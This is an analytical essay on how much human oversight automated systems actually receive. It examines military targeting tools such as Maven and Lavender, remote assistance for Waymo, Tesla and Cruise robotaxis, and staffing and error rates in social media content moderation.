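The Air Force had more video than its analysts could use. By 2015, drones and other aircraft were filming nearly half a million hours a year, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The Air Force capped its Predator and Reaper patrols at 65. Air Force Secretary Michael Donley said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Balancing Act* that this was partly to save money and partly because the sensors collected far more than analysts could fully use.

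In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, at first to find objects in drone video automatically. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data on a shared map and helps users choose targets. The best-known statistic about the system is that about 20 people using it matched the output of the roughly 2,000 staff of the targeting operation in the Iraq war that began in 2003. The statistic comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the system.

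The estimate of a hundredfold saving is somewhat doubtful because it compares exercises with a real war fought two decades earlier with older computers and communications. It also measures how efficiently the staff processed targets, not how often they were right. The 20 people counted are those using the software, and do not include the engineers who maintain it, the annotators who labeled its training images or the crews who fly the aircraft. Software has probably greatly reduced the number of people needed in the targeting cell, but nobody has published a count that shows how much the total number of people involved fell.

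The corps also set itself a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to select or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work and only one looked at each target, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. In Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Katrina Manson reported that one targeting officer could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That would cut the officer's time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Manson also reported that the corps's analysts could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 percent. At those rates, analysts, who are more accurate, need to check the software's proposals carefully.

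The most serious allegations about rushed approval concern Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender assessed how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said the army checked a sample of several hundred, found the system about 90 percent accurate, and then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

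The Israeli military denied this. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

This disagreement is partly about words, because a database that cross-references sources can also rank people. The important part is about what analysts did. Officers could have spent only 20 seconds on a review even though a rule required independent examination, so the rule does not refute their account. But six anonymous officers cannot establish how thousands of reviews were done, and some units may have been more careful than theirs. Records of how long each review took would resolve much of the dispute, but the military has not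 published any.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names would take one person 206 hours, or about five weeks of work. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 names would be wrong, and checking that a target is male would catch only the wrong names that belonged to women. In the same five weeks, 31 people could review every name for ten minutes each. Officers with the right training and languages may have been scarce, but 31 is not a large number for an army at war. If the officers' account is accurate, the short reviews look more like a choice about priorities than an unavoidable result of the volume.

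Few of the five measures are available for these systems.

| Measure | Predator or Reaper patrol | Maven | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 170 (Air Force) or 212 (The Guardian) | About 20 users, by the corps's estimate | Not published |
| People on duty | Perhaps six to nine watching the video | Not published | Not published |
| Intervention rate | Not meaningful, since people control the aircraft throughout | Not published | Not published |
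| Share of decisions touched | Every strike | Not published | Every target, according to both sides |
| Human time per decision | More than four hours of watching in Uruzgan | 45 seconds for one officer at his fastest | About 20 seconds, according to *+972*; disputed |

In Uruzgan, three crew members and six analysts watching for four hours would have watched three vehicles for a combined 36 hours, or about an hour for each passenger, and they still got it wrong. Long observation does not guarantee a good decision, particularly when observers expect to see an enemy. But a 20-second review leaves no time for most of what might have helped, such as asking a second analyst or waiting to see which way a vehicle turns. Such a review would still satisfy a diplomatic commitment that a person must approve every strike.

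### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of these systems reply, with good reason, that software can take over the dull work and leave analysts free for harder checks. People are poor at watching empty roads for 12 hours, and software does not get tired. If it picked out the few minutes that mattered, an analyst could spend the shift studying those. A shared map could also have helped in Uruzgan if it had shown the ground commander the convoy's direction and the screener's doubts directly.

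For this to happen, though, commanders have to spend the saved time on checking. The officer in Manson's article said he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. He could have used Maven to approve the same 30 in about 23 minutes and spent the other 37 on the doubtful ones. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that with a newer system it had produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. Both men described the benefit as more targets, rather than more time to check them.

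An army could publish how often its reviewers reject the names a targeting system proposes, to show that they do more than approve them. If the system is wrong about one name in ten, reviewers who catch its errors should reject about a tenth of the names. A rejection rate close to zero would mean that nearly all the errors were getting through, however many people had approved them.

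## Driverless taxis and their remote assistants

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, makes ordinary turns and stops without human approval, whereas someone had to approve every strike in the military cases. When the taxi's software requests help, a remote worker gives advice or confirmation, but the vehicle still drives itself. Companies call this remote assistance.

Much of what the public knows about remote assistants' work comes from letters that seven companies wrote in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked them about it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the letter from a company that runs driverless trucks, compares the assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Ryan McNamara, head of operations at Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, objected in his letter to a comparison with aircraft dispatchers.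 A dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, whereas a Waymo assistant typically spends seconds on one car and then helps another.

### From request to answer

If a Waymo car reaches a half-blocked street and its software cannot tell which way around the cones is open, the software sends a request for help. Waymo's system assigns the request to an available assistant who has passed a test for that kind of task. Tasks range in difficulty from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. *Shifting, Not Shrinking* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023) quotes an industry expert who said the assistant's screen shows the view from every working camera, overlaid with data from the car's laser sensors.

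The car keeps driving itself, or waits, while the assistant reviews the situation. According to McNamara, the answer arrives on average "a matter of seconds" after the request. Signal travel time is a small part of that, about 150 milliseconds one way between the car and a US center and 250 milliseconds for a center abroad. The software then compares the advice with what the sensors show, and can follow it, delay acting on it or reject it. In one Waymo video, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

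McNamara wrote that the software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an assistant replies. It also sends some requests as an additional check when it could proceed confidently. The number of requests therefore overstates how many decisions people influence.

The assistant's role is somewhat different at other companies. A Motional car in an ambiguous situation typically stops, then sends a proposed plan for the assistant to approve or replace. May Mobility's assistants approve or suggest maneuvers that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behavior.

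Besides answering questions, Waymo's assistants respond to crashes. When a Waymo car struck a student near a Santa Monica elementary school, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The assistant could not have prevented the impact. McNamara says remote assistance isn't designed to avoid collisions, which the software must do by itself.

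### The software decides when a person looks

Waymo's assistants do not watch any car between requests, so they avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that failed in Uber's test car in Tempe. But as with the Seoul delivery robots, a person looks only when the software detects a problem, even if more assistants are on duty.

Waymo's software may fail to detect closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Waymo cars entered closed lanes at least eight times between October 1 and November 6, 2026. Three more did so within days of a software update meant to reduce the problem. California's regulators faulted the cars for "improperly recognizing" closed lanes and banned them from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Wilkins does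 not say whether any of the eleven cars contacted an assistant. If the software mistook the closed lanes for open ones, the cars probably did not.

Passengers can fill some of this gap, because they see the road and can call for help. But 47.9 percent of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so nobody in the car could notice a mistake.

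### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla gives its staff more direct control over its cars. Karen Steakley, its public policy director, wrote in Tesla's reply to Markey that operators can change a car's path, move it a short way forward or back, and drive it remotely as a last resort. An operator can take over only when the car is stationary or moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla says remote driving lets it promptly move a car from a bad position without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services.

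This is teleoperation, and delays in the video and controls matter much more here than when a remote assistant only gives advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph covers about 1.3 meters in that time. That might be acceptable on an empty shoulder but not beside a pedestrian, so the speed limit is sensible. Tesla did not disclose its delay.

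Waymo has built a more limited tool. It lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

A Tesla operator connected to a car can do more to change what happens than a Waymo assistant can, and Sterz and colleagues list this kind of causal power as one of the conditions for oversight. But the operator has no more say than the assistant over when to look. Steakley wrote that operators do not connect to cars at will and that the software assigns them when a car or rider requests help.

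### Counting Waymo's assistants

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. Its fleet had 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per assistant on duty, and drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week, which is about one hour for every 340 miles or 34 rides.

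If every assistant worked without pause, each vehicle could get 84 seconds of human attention an hour. At roughly five employees per post, Waymo would need about 350 assistants in total. Half of its assistants are in the Philippines, where Waymo supervises them through outside vendors.

The 43-to-1 ratio is an average over the day and includes cars that are parked or charging, so it does not measure how many moving cars each assistant covers on a Friday evening. The 70 assistants also include the Event Response Team, which deals with crashes, police and towing and may spend a long time on one car. Most importantly, the ratio does not measure how often assistants intervene. It would be the same whether 340 miles of driving produced three requests or a hundred.

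Waymo recalled more than 4,400 cars in November 2026, according to Wilkins, so its fleet had grown by almost half since February. If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, there would be 63 vehicles per assistant. It would need about 103 on duty to keep February's ratio.

Hubbard's analysis of data from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state agency that regulates robotaxi services, provides something closer to an intervention rate. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or once every 206 miles. This count excludes requests that assistants answered while the car was still moving. If it follows the commission's definition of a stoppage, it also excludes stops shorter than two minutes.

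If cars stop once every 206 miles and each assistant covers 340 miles of driving an hour, an assistant would handle fewer than two stops an hour. This estimate is rough because it combines worldwide staffing from February with California stops from the summer. Still, it suggests that assistants either have a lot of spare time or mostly handle shorter requests, the number of which Waymo does not publish.

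McNamara told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that he expected this to continue. Assisted stops per mile were flat between the second and third quarters, but two quarters of data are too little to refute him, and requests could have fallen even if long stops did not. Assisted stops per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to 4 because Waymo's cars drove 18 percent more miles while giving 3 percent fewer rides.

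Staffing ratios for Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, differed widely by source. In November 2023, weeks after California suspended Cruise's permits following a crash, *The New York Times* reported that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise answered that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and that cars received assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. For 100 cars, the first ratio gives 150 workers and the second gives 5 to 7 assistants on duty, or perhaps 25 to 35 on the payroll. Both ratios could be correct if most of the 150 workers had jobs other than remote assistance.

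Cruise's figures also imply that its assistants were busy for about 30 to 80 percent of a shift. The low end assumes 15 cars per assistant, each needing help 2 percent of the time, and the high end assumes 20 cars at 4 percent. Waymo has published the number of cars per assistant but not the share of time they need help, so outsiders can't make the same calculation for its assistants. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

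| Measure | Waymo, 2026 | Tesla, 2026 | Cruise, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | Not given; about 350 assistants by shift arithmetic | Not given | 1.5 workers per vehicle, in all operations jobs |
| People on duty | About 70 assistants | Not given | One assistant per 15 to 20 vehicles |
| Intervention rate | Requests withheld; 4.9 assisted stops per 1,000 miles in California | Withheld | Once every 2.5 to 5 miles |
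| Share of decisions touched | Withheld | Withheld | Help during 2 to 4 percent of driving time |
| Seconds per decision | A matter of seconds, including the wait | Not given | Not given |

Cruise's rate and Waymo's are not comparable, because Cruise's probably included brief sessions with moving cars.

### The rest of the workforce

Remote assistants are a small part of the staff behind a robotaxi. To identify the other jobs, Kaplan and colleagues interviewed 13 experts with knowledge of six companies, took 11 robotaxi rides in 2022, and drew on earlier studies of taxi and Uber drivers. Besides driving, an Uber driver cleans and refuels the car, answers questions, helps disabled passengers, and talks to the police after a crash. A robotaxi company automates the driving and divides most of the other tasks among several kinds of workers.

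Service technicians clean the cars, start their software and download their data. Tele-assistants help the software and talk to riders, and field support agents, many of them former safety drivers, go out to cars that have broken down or crashed. Mechanics maintain sensors as well as engines and brakes. Some companies also keep human dispatchers to spread the cars around a city. Kaplan and colleagues list no worker who helps disabled passengers as drivers do, so that part of the driver's job may pass to the rider, just as customers of the Seoul delivery robots have to walk downstairs themselves.

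That study did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, and it left out programmers and the people who train the driving software. The group later used a model to estimate that frontline jobs would fall by 57 to 76 percent, leaving 24 to 43 of every 100 in a conventional service. If one assistant per 43 vehicles were the only replacement for the drivers, only two or three of every 100 would remain. Most of the remaining jobs must be in cleaning, charging, repair and recovery, which the service needs but which do not involve watching the road. Such a model has to assume, among other things, staffing ratios that companies mostly withhold.

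These numbers indicate that robotaxis save a lot of labor but still need far more of it than the ratio of cars to assistants suggests.

### What the companies would not tell the senator

Markey asked how often remote assistance happened and what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan. All seven companies refused to give a rate. McNamara called Waymo's figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests was not "material" because the software resolves most of them without help. May Mobility objected that comparisons would be misleading because companies count differently.

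These are reasonable objections to publishing only the number of requests. They are much weaker against the second number Markey asked for, the share of sessions in which a person changed the car's plan, because it excludes requests that led to no change.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent in 2026. These percentages alone do not show whether the total number of interactions fell. If all other interactions stayed constant, the total fell by almost nine-tenths, whereas if the total stayed constant, the others increased ninefold. Motional attributes the change to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, so the total may well have fallen.

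The companies were more open about transmission delay, or latency. Markey's office found average one-way delays ranging from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The office treats this range as evidence of serious risk, but the research it cites concerns remote driving, and it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay makes remote advice dangerous. For advice, the assistant's response time matters far more than latency. A car at 30 mph travels about 3 meters in a quarter of a second, but 67 meters if the assistant takes five seconds to answer.

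Working conditions also vary, and they may affect how carefully assistants answer. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's assistants work shifts of less than eight hours and must take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad, and those in the Philippines need a Philippine driver's license, not a US one. Markey's office argues that a foreign license does not show knowledge of US road rules. Waymo says it trains these assistants in local US rules and leaves the most complex tasks to its US staff. The other companies' assistants hold US licenses, except for a few at Motional who have physical disabilities.

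The companies' main defense was that bad advice should do no harm. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk," and the others gave similar assurances.

### The school bus in Austin

An incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, tested this defense. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a school bus that had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction stopped, as Texas law requires, before any other vehicle did. Its software then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash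 occurred.

In the cyclist video, the software could reject bad advice because the sensors had detected the cyclist. In the bus case, it had requested help with something it could not determine confidently, so it had much less basis for overruling the assistant's answer. The road past the bus may also have been clear, so a check for obstacles might have found nothing wrong. The ability to reject advice therefore protects less against wrong answers about the scene around the car than against suggestions the car can check for itself.

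The remote assistant's answer also made things worse. The car had already stopped correctly and would have obeyed the law by staying there until the bus moved. People added to a system make mistakes of their own, and they may make quite a few when they answer yes-or-no questions in seconds.

Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked a US license or had received outdated images. Neither seems likely to explain the error, because the assistant was in Michigan and the stop arms were still out when the car moved, so images a fraction of a second old would have shown them. Five other vehicles passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to remote work.

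One case does not show how often assistants give wrong answers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, is examining a larger pattern of Waymo cars passing school buses. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reported that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix. The agency describes cars that slow or stop and then pass the bus. The Austin case fits that description, but a car could also stop and then set off without consulting an assistant.

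### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a January 30 filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) explained that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases the software also sends an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer.

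The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 PM, Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and worked to park its cars or return them to depots.

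Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events" of two minutes or more, which the CPUC describes as cases where vehicles "are not moving when they should be." In over 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo noted that the total also includes stops with other causes, such as traffic jams, so the number at dark signals was lower.

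The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported this count of 1,593 long stops as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled." That cannot be right, because only 829 robotaxis were there, and they averaged almost two long stops each. The same page's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with the filing, since 63 is just under 4 percent of 1,593.

The effects on emergency services were more serious than the traffic. According to the SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered crews. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two cars that emergency workers had to move and declines to speculate further. San Francisco acknowledged in comments to the commission that its own records did not give a full picture, but said that 911 dispatchers and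 the crews they were supporting had faced long waits. According to the SFCTA, Waymo acknowledged that the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews, so workers who needed a car moved had to wait.

Waymo was slow to release these facts. It first declined to give regulators the number of stalled cars or a timeline of the blackout, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but disclosed both three weeks later. At a city hearing on March 2, it would not give the ratio of remote operators to cars, although figures it had published two weeks earlier gave that ratio for the whole fleet.

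*How many systems one person can supervise* explained why a shared pool of assistants copes badly when many cars need help for the same reason. Just after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised a different question in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, which was whether a car that waits in a traffic lane for a person is fully driving itself. Waymo classes its system as level 4 on the industry's scale, meaning it can bring itself to safety without a person taking over. Smith wrote that a system that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, which still depends on a person in some situations.

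His argument describes a problem that the companies' assurances do not cover. McNamara told Markey that a car that loses contact with remote assistance can find a place to pull over. In the blackout, the cars were still in contact but had to wait in a long queue for an answer, and some stayed where they were. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who handles one request at a time may not know which car has to move first.

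### Fewer requests

Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars request help. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests about dark traffic signals. Staff also get internal alerts when these requests suddenly increase, so they can react sooner than they did in December. The company described better emergency procedures and more training, but at the March hearing it would not say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

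There is a good case that the confirmations were needless. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first account of the blackout, says the company introduced them as a precaution during early deployment. The rule for dark signals is simple, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. A car stopped in an intersection is a hazard, so a check that takes several minutes can cause more danger than it prevents. Assistants who confirm the same thing hundreds of times may also stop looking carefully, and the school bus case shows that their answers can be wrong. If a person marks the blackout on a map, that still takes human judgment, but only once for the whole district.

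The change may have weakened oversight, because traffic at intersections is less predictable during a blackout. Drivers ignore the four-way rule, pedestrians cross where they can, and police officers direct traffic by hand, as they did in San Francisco. The software can use a regional marker to identify why the light is off, but not to interpret an officer's signals. In November 2026 Waymo filed a recall to improve how its cars handle intersections with manual traffic control. Wilkins's report doesn't link the recall to the blackout change, but the recall does show that the software was still making mistakes in a situation that blackouts make common. If the marker makes the cars proceed with too little caution, it does so across the district, whereas one assistant's wrong answer affects one car.

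The 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence than they seem, because Waymo has not disclosed how many of them an assistant confirmed. The company could largely settle whether the confirmations improved safety by publishing, from its logs, how often assistants told a car not to proceed at a dark signal and how often they were right. If assistants almost never stopped a car, the confirmations mostly caused delay. But if they kept one car in a hundred from driving into danger, they would have prevented about 70 dangerous crossings in a day, assuming the software had asked about every signal.

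Based on the public evidence, removing most of the confirmations was probably right for ordinary dark signals, but it is harder to defend where police or crowds have taken over the road. Waymo wrote that it was refining the checks "to match our current scale," which suggests that fleet size influenced the decision as well as the software's ability. Other remedies would have kept the confirmations and made the wait for an answer less harmful. A car could clear the intersection before it waits. A company can also take cars off the road when its assistants get busy. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its assistants' workload in real time and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. During a blackout, that would mean fewer rides, but the remaining cars could still get answers from an assistant.

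## Content moderation

Content moderation is deciding which posts a social media platform removes, restricts or leaves up. Software now makes most of these decisions. Human moderators mainly see the posts that software or users flag, much as Waymo's assistants see only the cars that request help. Moderators' decisions also become training data. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is replacing many moderators with language models trained on such decisions.

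### The path of a post

When someone uploads a photo to Facebook, software compares it with images that have already broken the rules and usually removes it if it is a copy, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Programs called classifiers also estimate how likely the photo is to break particular rules. Depending on the result, Facebook leaves the photo alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it, or puts it in a queue for a human reviewer. Software orders the queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.

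The reviewer decides whether the photo stays and, if not, records which rule it broke. The person who posted it can then appeal. Meta's median time to decide such appeals was 0.9 hours in the first half of 2025. Someone who loses may be able to appeal again to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear such cases, or to an outside body in the EU. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the centre's experts check whether a platform followed its own policies, but the platform does not have to accept their decision.

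Meta audits random samples of decisions by both software and reviewers. Before it launches a new classifier, it runs the classifier without letting it act, and reviewers judge what it would have done. After the launch, engineers track how many appeals succeed. If the numbers look abnormal, they may have people check a sample of the classifier's decisions, or withdraw the classifier. Meta also trains its classifiers on reviewers' ordinary decisions.

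People choose the rules, decide the uncertain cases, and check samples of the rest. Score thresholds determine which cases count as uncertain. In a simple version, the classifier removes posts that score above an upper threshold, ignores those below a lower one, and sends the posts in between to people. A company can change the amount of human work overnight by moving either threshold, without improving the classifier.

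The thresholds also affect what the software learns. A post that scores too low for review gets a human label only if a user reports it or an auditor happens to pick it. If the classifier consistently gives low scores to a new kind of abuse, the training data may contain few examples of it.

### What the threshold does to the workload

Take 10 million posts, of which 0.1 percent, or 10,000, break the rules. Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

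10,000 × 0.9 + 9,990,000 × 0.01 = 9,000 + 99,900 = 108,900 flags

Reviewing about 108,900 posts at one minute each takes 1,815 hours, or 227 eight-hour shifts. A platform that receives 10 million posts a day and reviews that many of them needs to employ about 375 reviewers, allowing for weekends, leave and training, even if nobody pauses between posts.

Only one flagged post in twelve breaks the rules, although the classifier judges 99 percent of all posts correctly. Harmless posts are so much more common that a 1 percent error rate on them produces far more false flags than there are real violations. A program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9 percent of the time, so overall accuracy is a very poor measure of a platform's moderation.

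The platform can cut the work in several ways. The invented figures below illustrate what it gives up by raising the threshold or speeding up review.

| Policy | Reviewer hours | Rule-breaking posts left up | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every flag for a minute, with no mistakes | 1,815 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Raise the threshold, so that the classifier flags 70 percent of violations and 0.1 percent of other posts | 283 | 3,000 | 0 |
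| Remove every flagged post automatically | 0 | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| Review each flag for 20 seconds, with one decision in ten wrong | 605 | 1,900 | 9,990 |

Raising the threshold reduces the work by 84 percent, and nobody complains about a wrongful removal. But it also leaves up 2,000 more rule-breaking posts, which removal counts don't include.

Automatic removal has the opposite effect. If 3 percent of the people affected appeal, appeals restore only about 3,000 of the 99,900 harmless posts. A more cautious platform would automate only the clearest violations, but this saves little labor. Even if software could identify all 9,000 real violations perfectly, reviewers would save 150 hours and still spend 1,665 hours on harmless posts. Saving much more time would require software that can clear harmless posts, since they account for most of the work.

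Faster review causes harm for the same reason. If reviewers are wrong one time in ten, they remove 9,990 harmless posts and only 8,100 that break the rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that its reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), Paul Barrett of New York University applied this rate to Facebook's roughly 3 million reviews a day and estimated 300,000 mistakes a day.

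### When the moderators went home

In March 2020, Facebook and YouTube sent most of their moderators home because of the coronavirus pandemic. Many could not do the work from home, partly because of privacy rules and the disturbing material involved. Both companies said they would rely more on software, and the shift created a natural experiment in moderation with fewer human moderators.

YouTube's transparency reports recorded a sharp change between the first and second quarters.

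| YouTube, worldwide | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | About 166,000 | About 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | About 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25 percent | 50 percent |

People appealed slightly under 3 percent of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second, as one would expect if a larger share of the removals were mistakes. YouTube said it had chosen to take down some harmless videos rather than leave harmful ones up, especially in areas such as child safety and violent extremism. In September 2020 its product chief, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more human reviewers because they made finer distinctions than software.

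At Facebook, the effect depended on the kind of post. The company acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter, up from 9.6 million in the first, but on only 911,000 posts about suicide and self-injury, down from 1.7 million. Facebook said it relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury, and that their decisions also helped its software find copies, so having fewer reviewers reduced removals by software too.

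Facebook's appeals data cannot show how accurate its moderation was, because the company lacked the staff to offer appeals consistently. Appeals and reinstatements fell steeply as a result, regardless of how many mistakes it made. YouTube's mistakes are easier to see because it kept appeals open and assigned extra staff to them.

People under lockdown also spent more time online that spring, and both companies introduced rules on coronavirus misinformation. Facebook attributed the rise in hate speech removals to better detection in languages including English, Spanish and Burmese, an improvement it might also have made with a full staff. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that YouTube changed how it counted appeals in June 2020 and corrected the reinstatement figures for late 2019, so comparisons with earlier periods are also unreliable.

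YouTube lost reviewers and lowered its standard for removal at the same time. Its figures reflect one company's choice about how to handle a staff shortage, so they don't show what would have happened if it had kept its thresholds and let the queue grow. The experience is still useful evidence against treating software and reviewers as interchangeable, at least with the software of 2020.

### Moderators and decisions in 2025 and 2026

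EU law now requires large platforms to publish information about their moderators and automated decisions. The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports of eight platforms with a public database in which the platforms must also record each moderation decision.

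| Measure | Facebook | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 40,000 in safety and security at Meta, not all of them reviewers | 3,738 moderators for the EU | 6,024 moderators |
| People on duty | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Error or reversal rate | 4.1 percent of automated actions reversed, including Instagram's | 4.8 percent of removed videos reinstated, worldwide | About 14 percent of automated decisions against users' content wrong |
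| Share of removals involving people | 19 percent in the EU | 6 percent in the EU | Unclear, because the two official records conflict |
| Seconds per decision | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The error rates are not comparable, because the platforms calculate them differently. YouTube bases its rate on precision, the share of posts its software acted on that broke the rules. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the software found. Facebook reported 96 percent precision but only 52 percent recall, so its automated systems were usually right when they acted but missed almost half of the violations. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 percent for users' content and 99.96 percent for advertisements. Software that found only 15 of every 10,000 violations would be close to useless, so YouTube probably calculated the 0.15 percent figure in some unusual way.

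The count of moderators by language is also hard to use. A moderator who speaks three languages can appear three times. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Meta listed all of its reviewers as proficient in English, though only 4 percent worked exclusively in English, and some of its Spanish- and Portuguese-language reviewers also handled posts from outside the EU. YouTube gave no language breakdown for its 6,024 moderators.

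Automated moderation makes more mistakes in some languages than in others. In the first half of 2025, Meta reversed 5.9 percent of automated actions on Facebook posts in Slovenian but 24.7 percent of those in Maltese. The rates for Italian and Spanish were also above 20 percent, so small languages were not always worse off. All 24 EU languages had a higher rate than the 4.1 percent that Meta gives for Facebook and Instagram together. That overall figure probably includes many easy decisions that involve no language, such as removing fake accounts, so it is a poor guide to how accurately software moderates text.

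Spam also raises the automated share. Software made 81 percent of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU, but almost half of those removals were spam. Without spam, the share falls to 66 percent. Software made 15 percent of removals for bullying and harassment and 11 percent for violence and incitement, where the meaning of a post depends heavily on who is speaking to whom.

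Appeals give a rough range for the share of Facebook's removals that are mistakes. Facebook received 2.25 million complaints about removals and restored 786,034 posts, although some of these restorations related to earlier complaints. The restored posts equal 3.3 percent of removals, which would be the error rate if every mistaken removal had been successfully appealed. They also equal about 35 percent of complaints, and the error rate would be closer to that if the removals nobody appealed were just as likely to be wrong. The true rate is probably in between, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The European Commission reports that users across all platforms have appealed 165 million decisions under the EU rules and won 30 percent of the time.

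### Replacing moderators

TikTok has cut its moderation workforce for the EU. It had 6,354 moderators in the figures it reported in October 2024 and 5,807 that December, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. Social Media Today reported that it had 3,738 by the first half of 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the October 2024 figures but 64 more than in late 2025.

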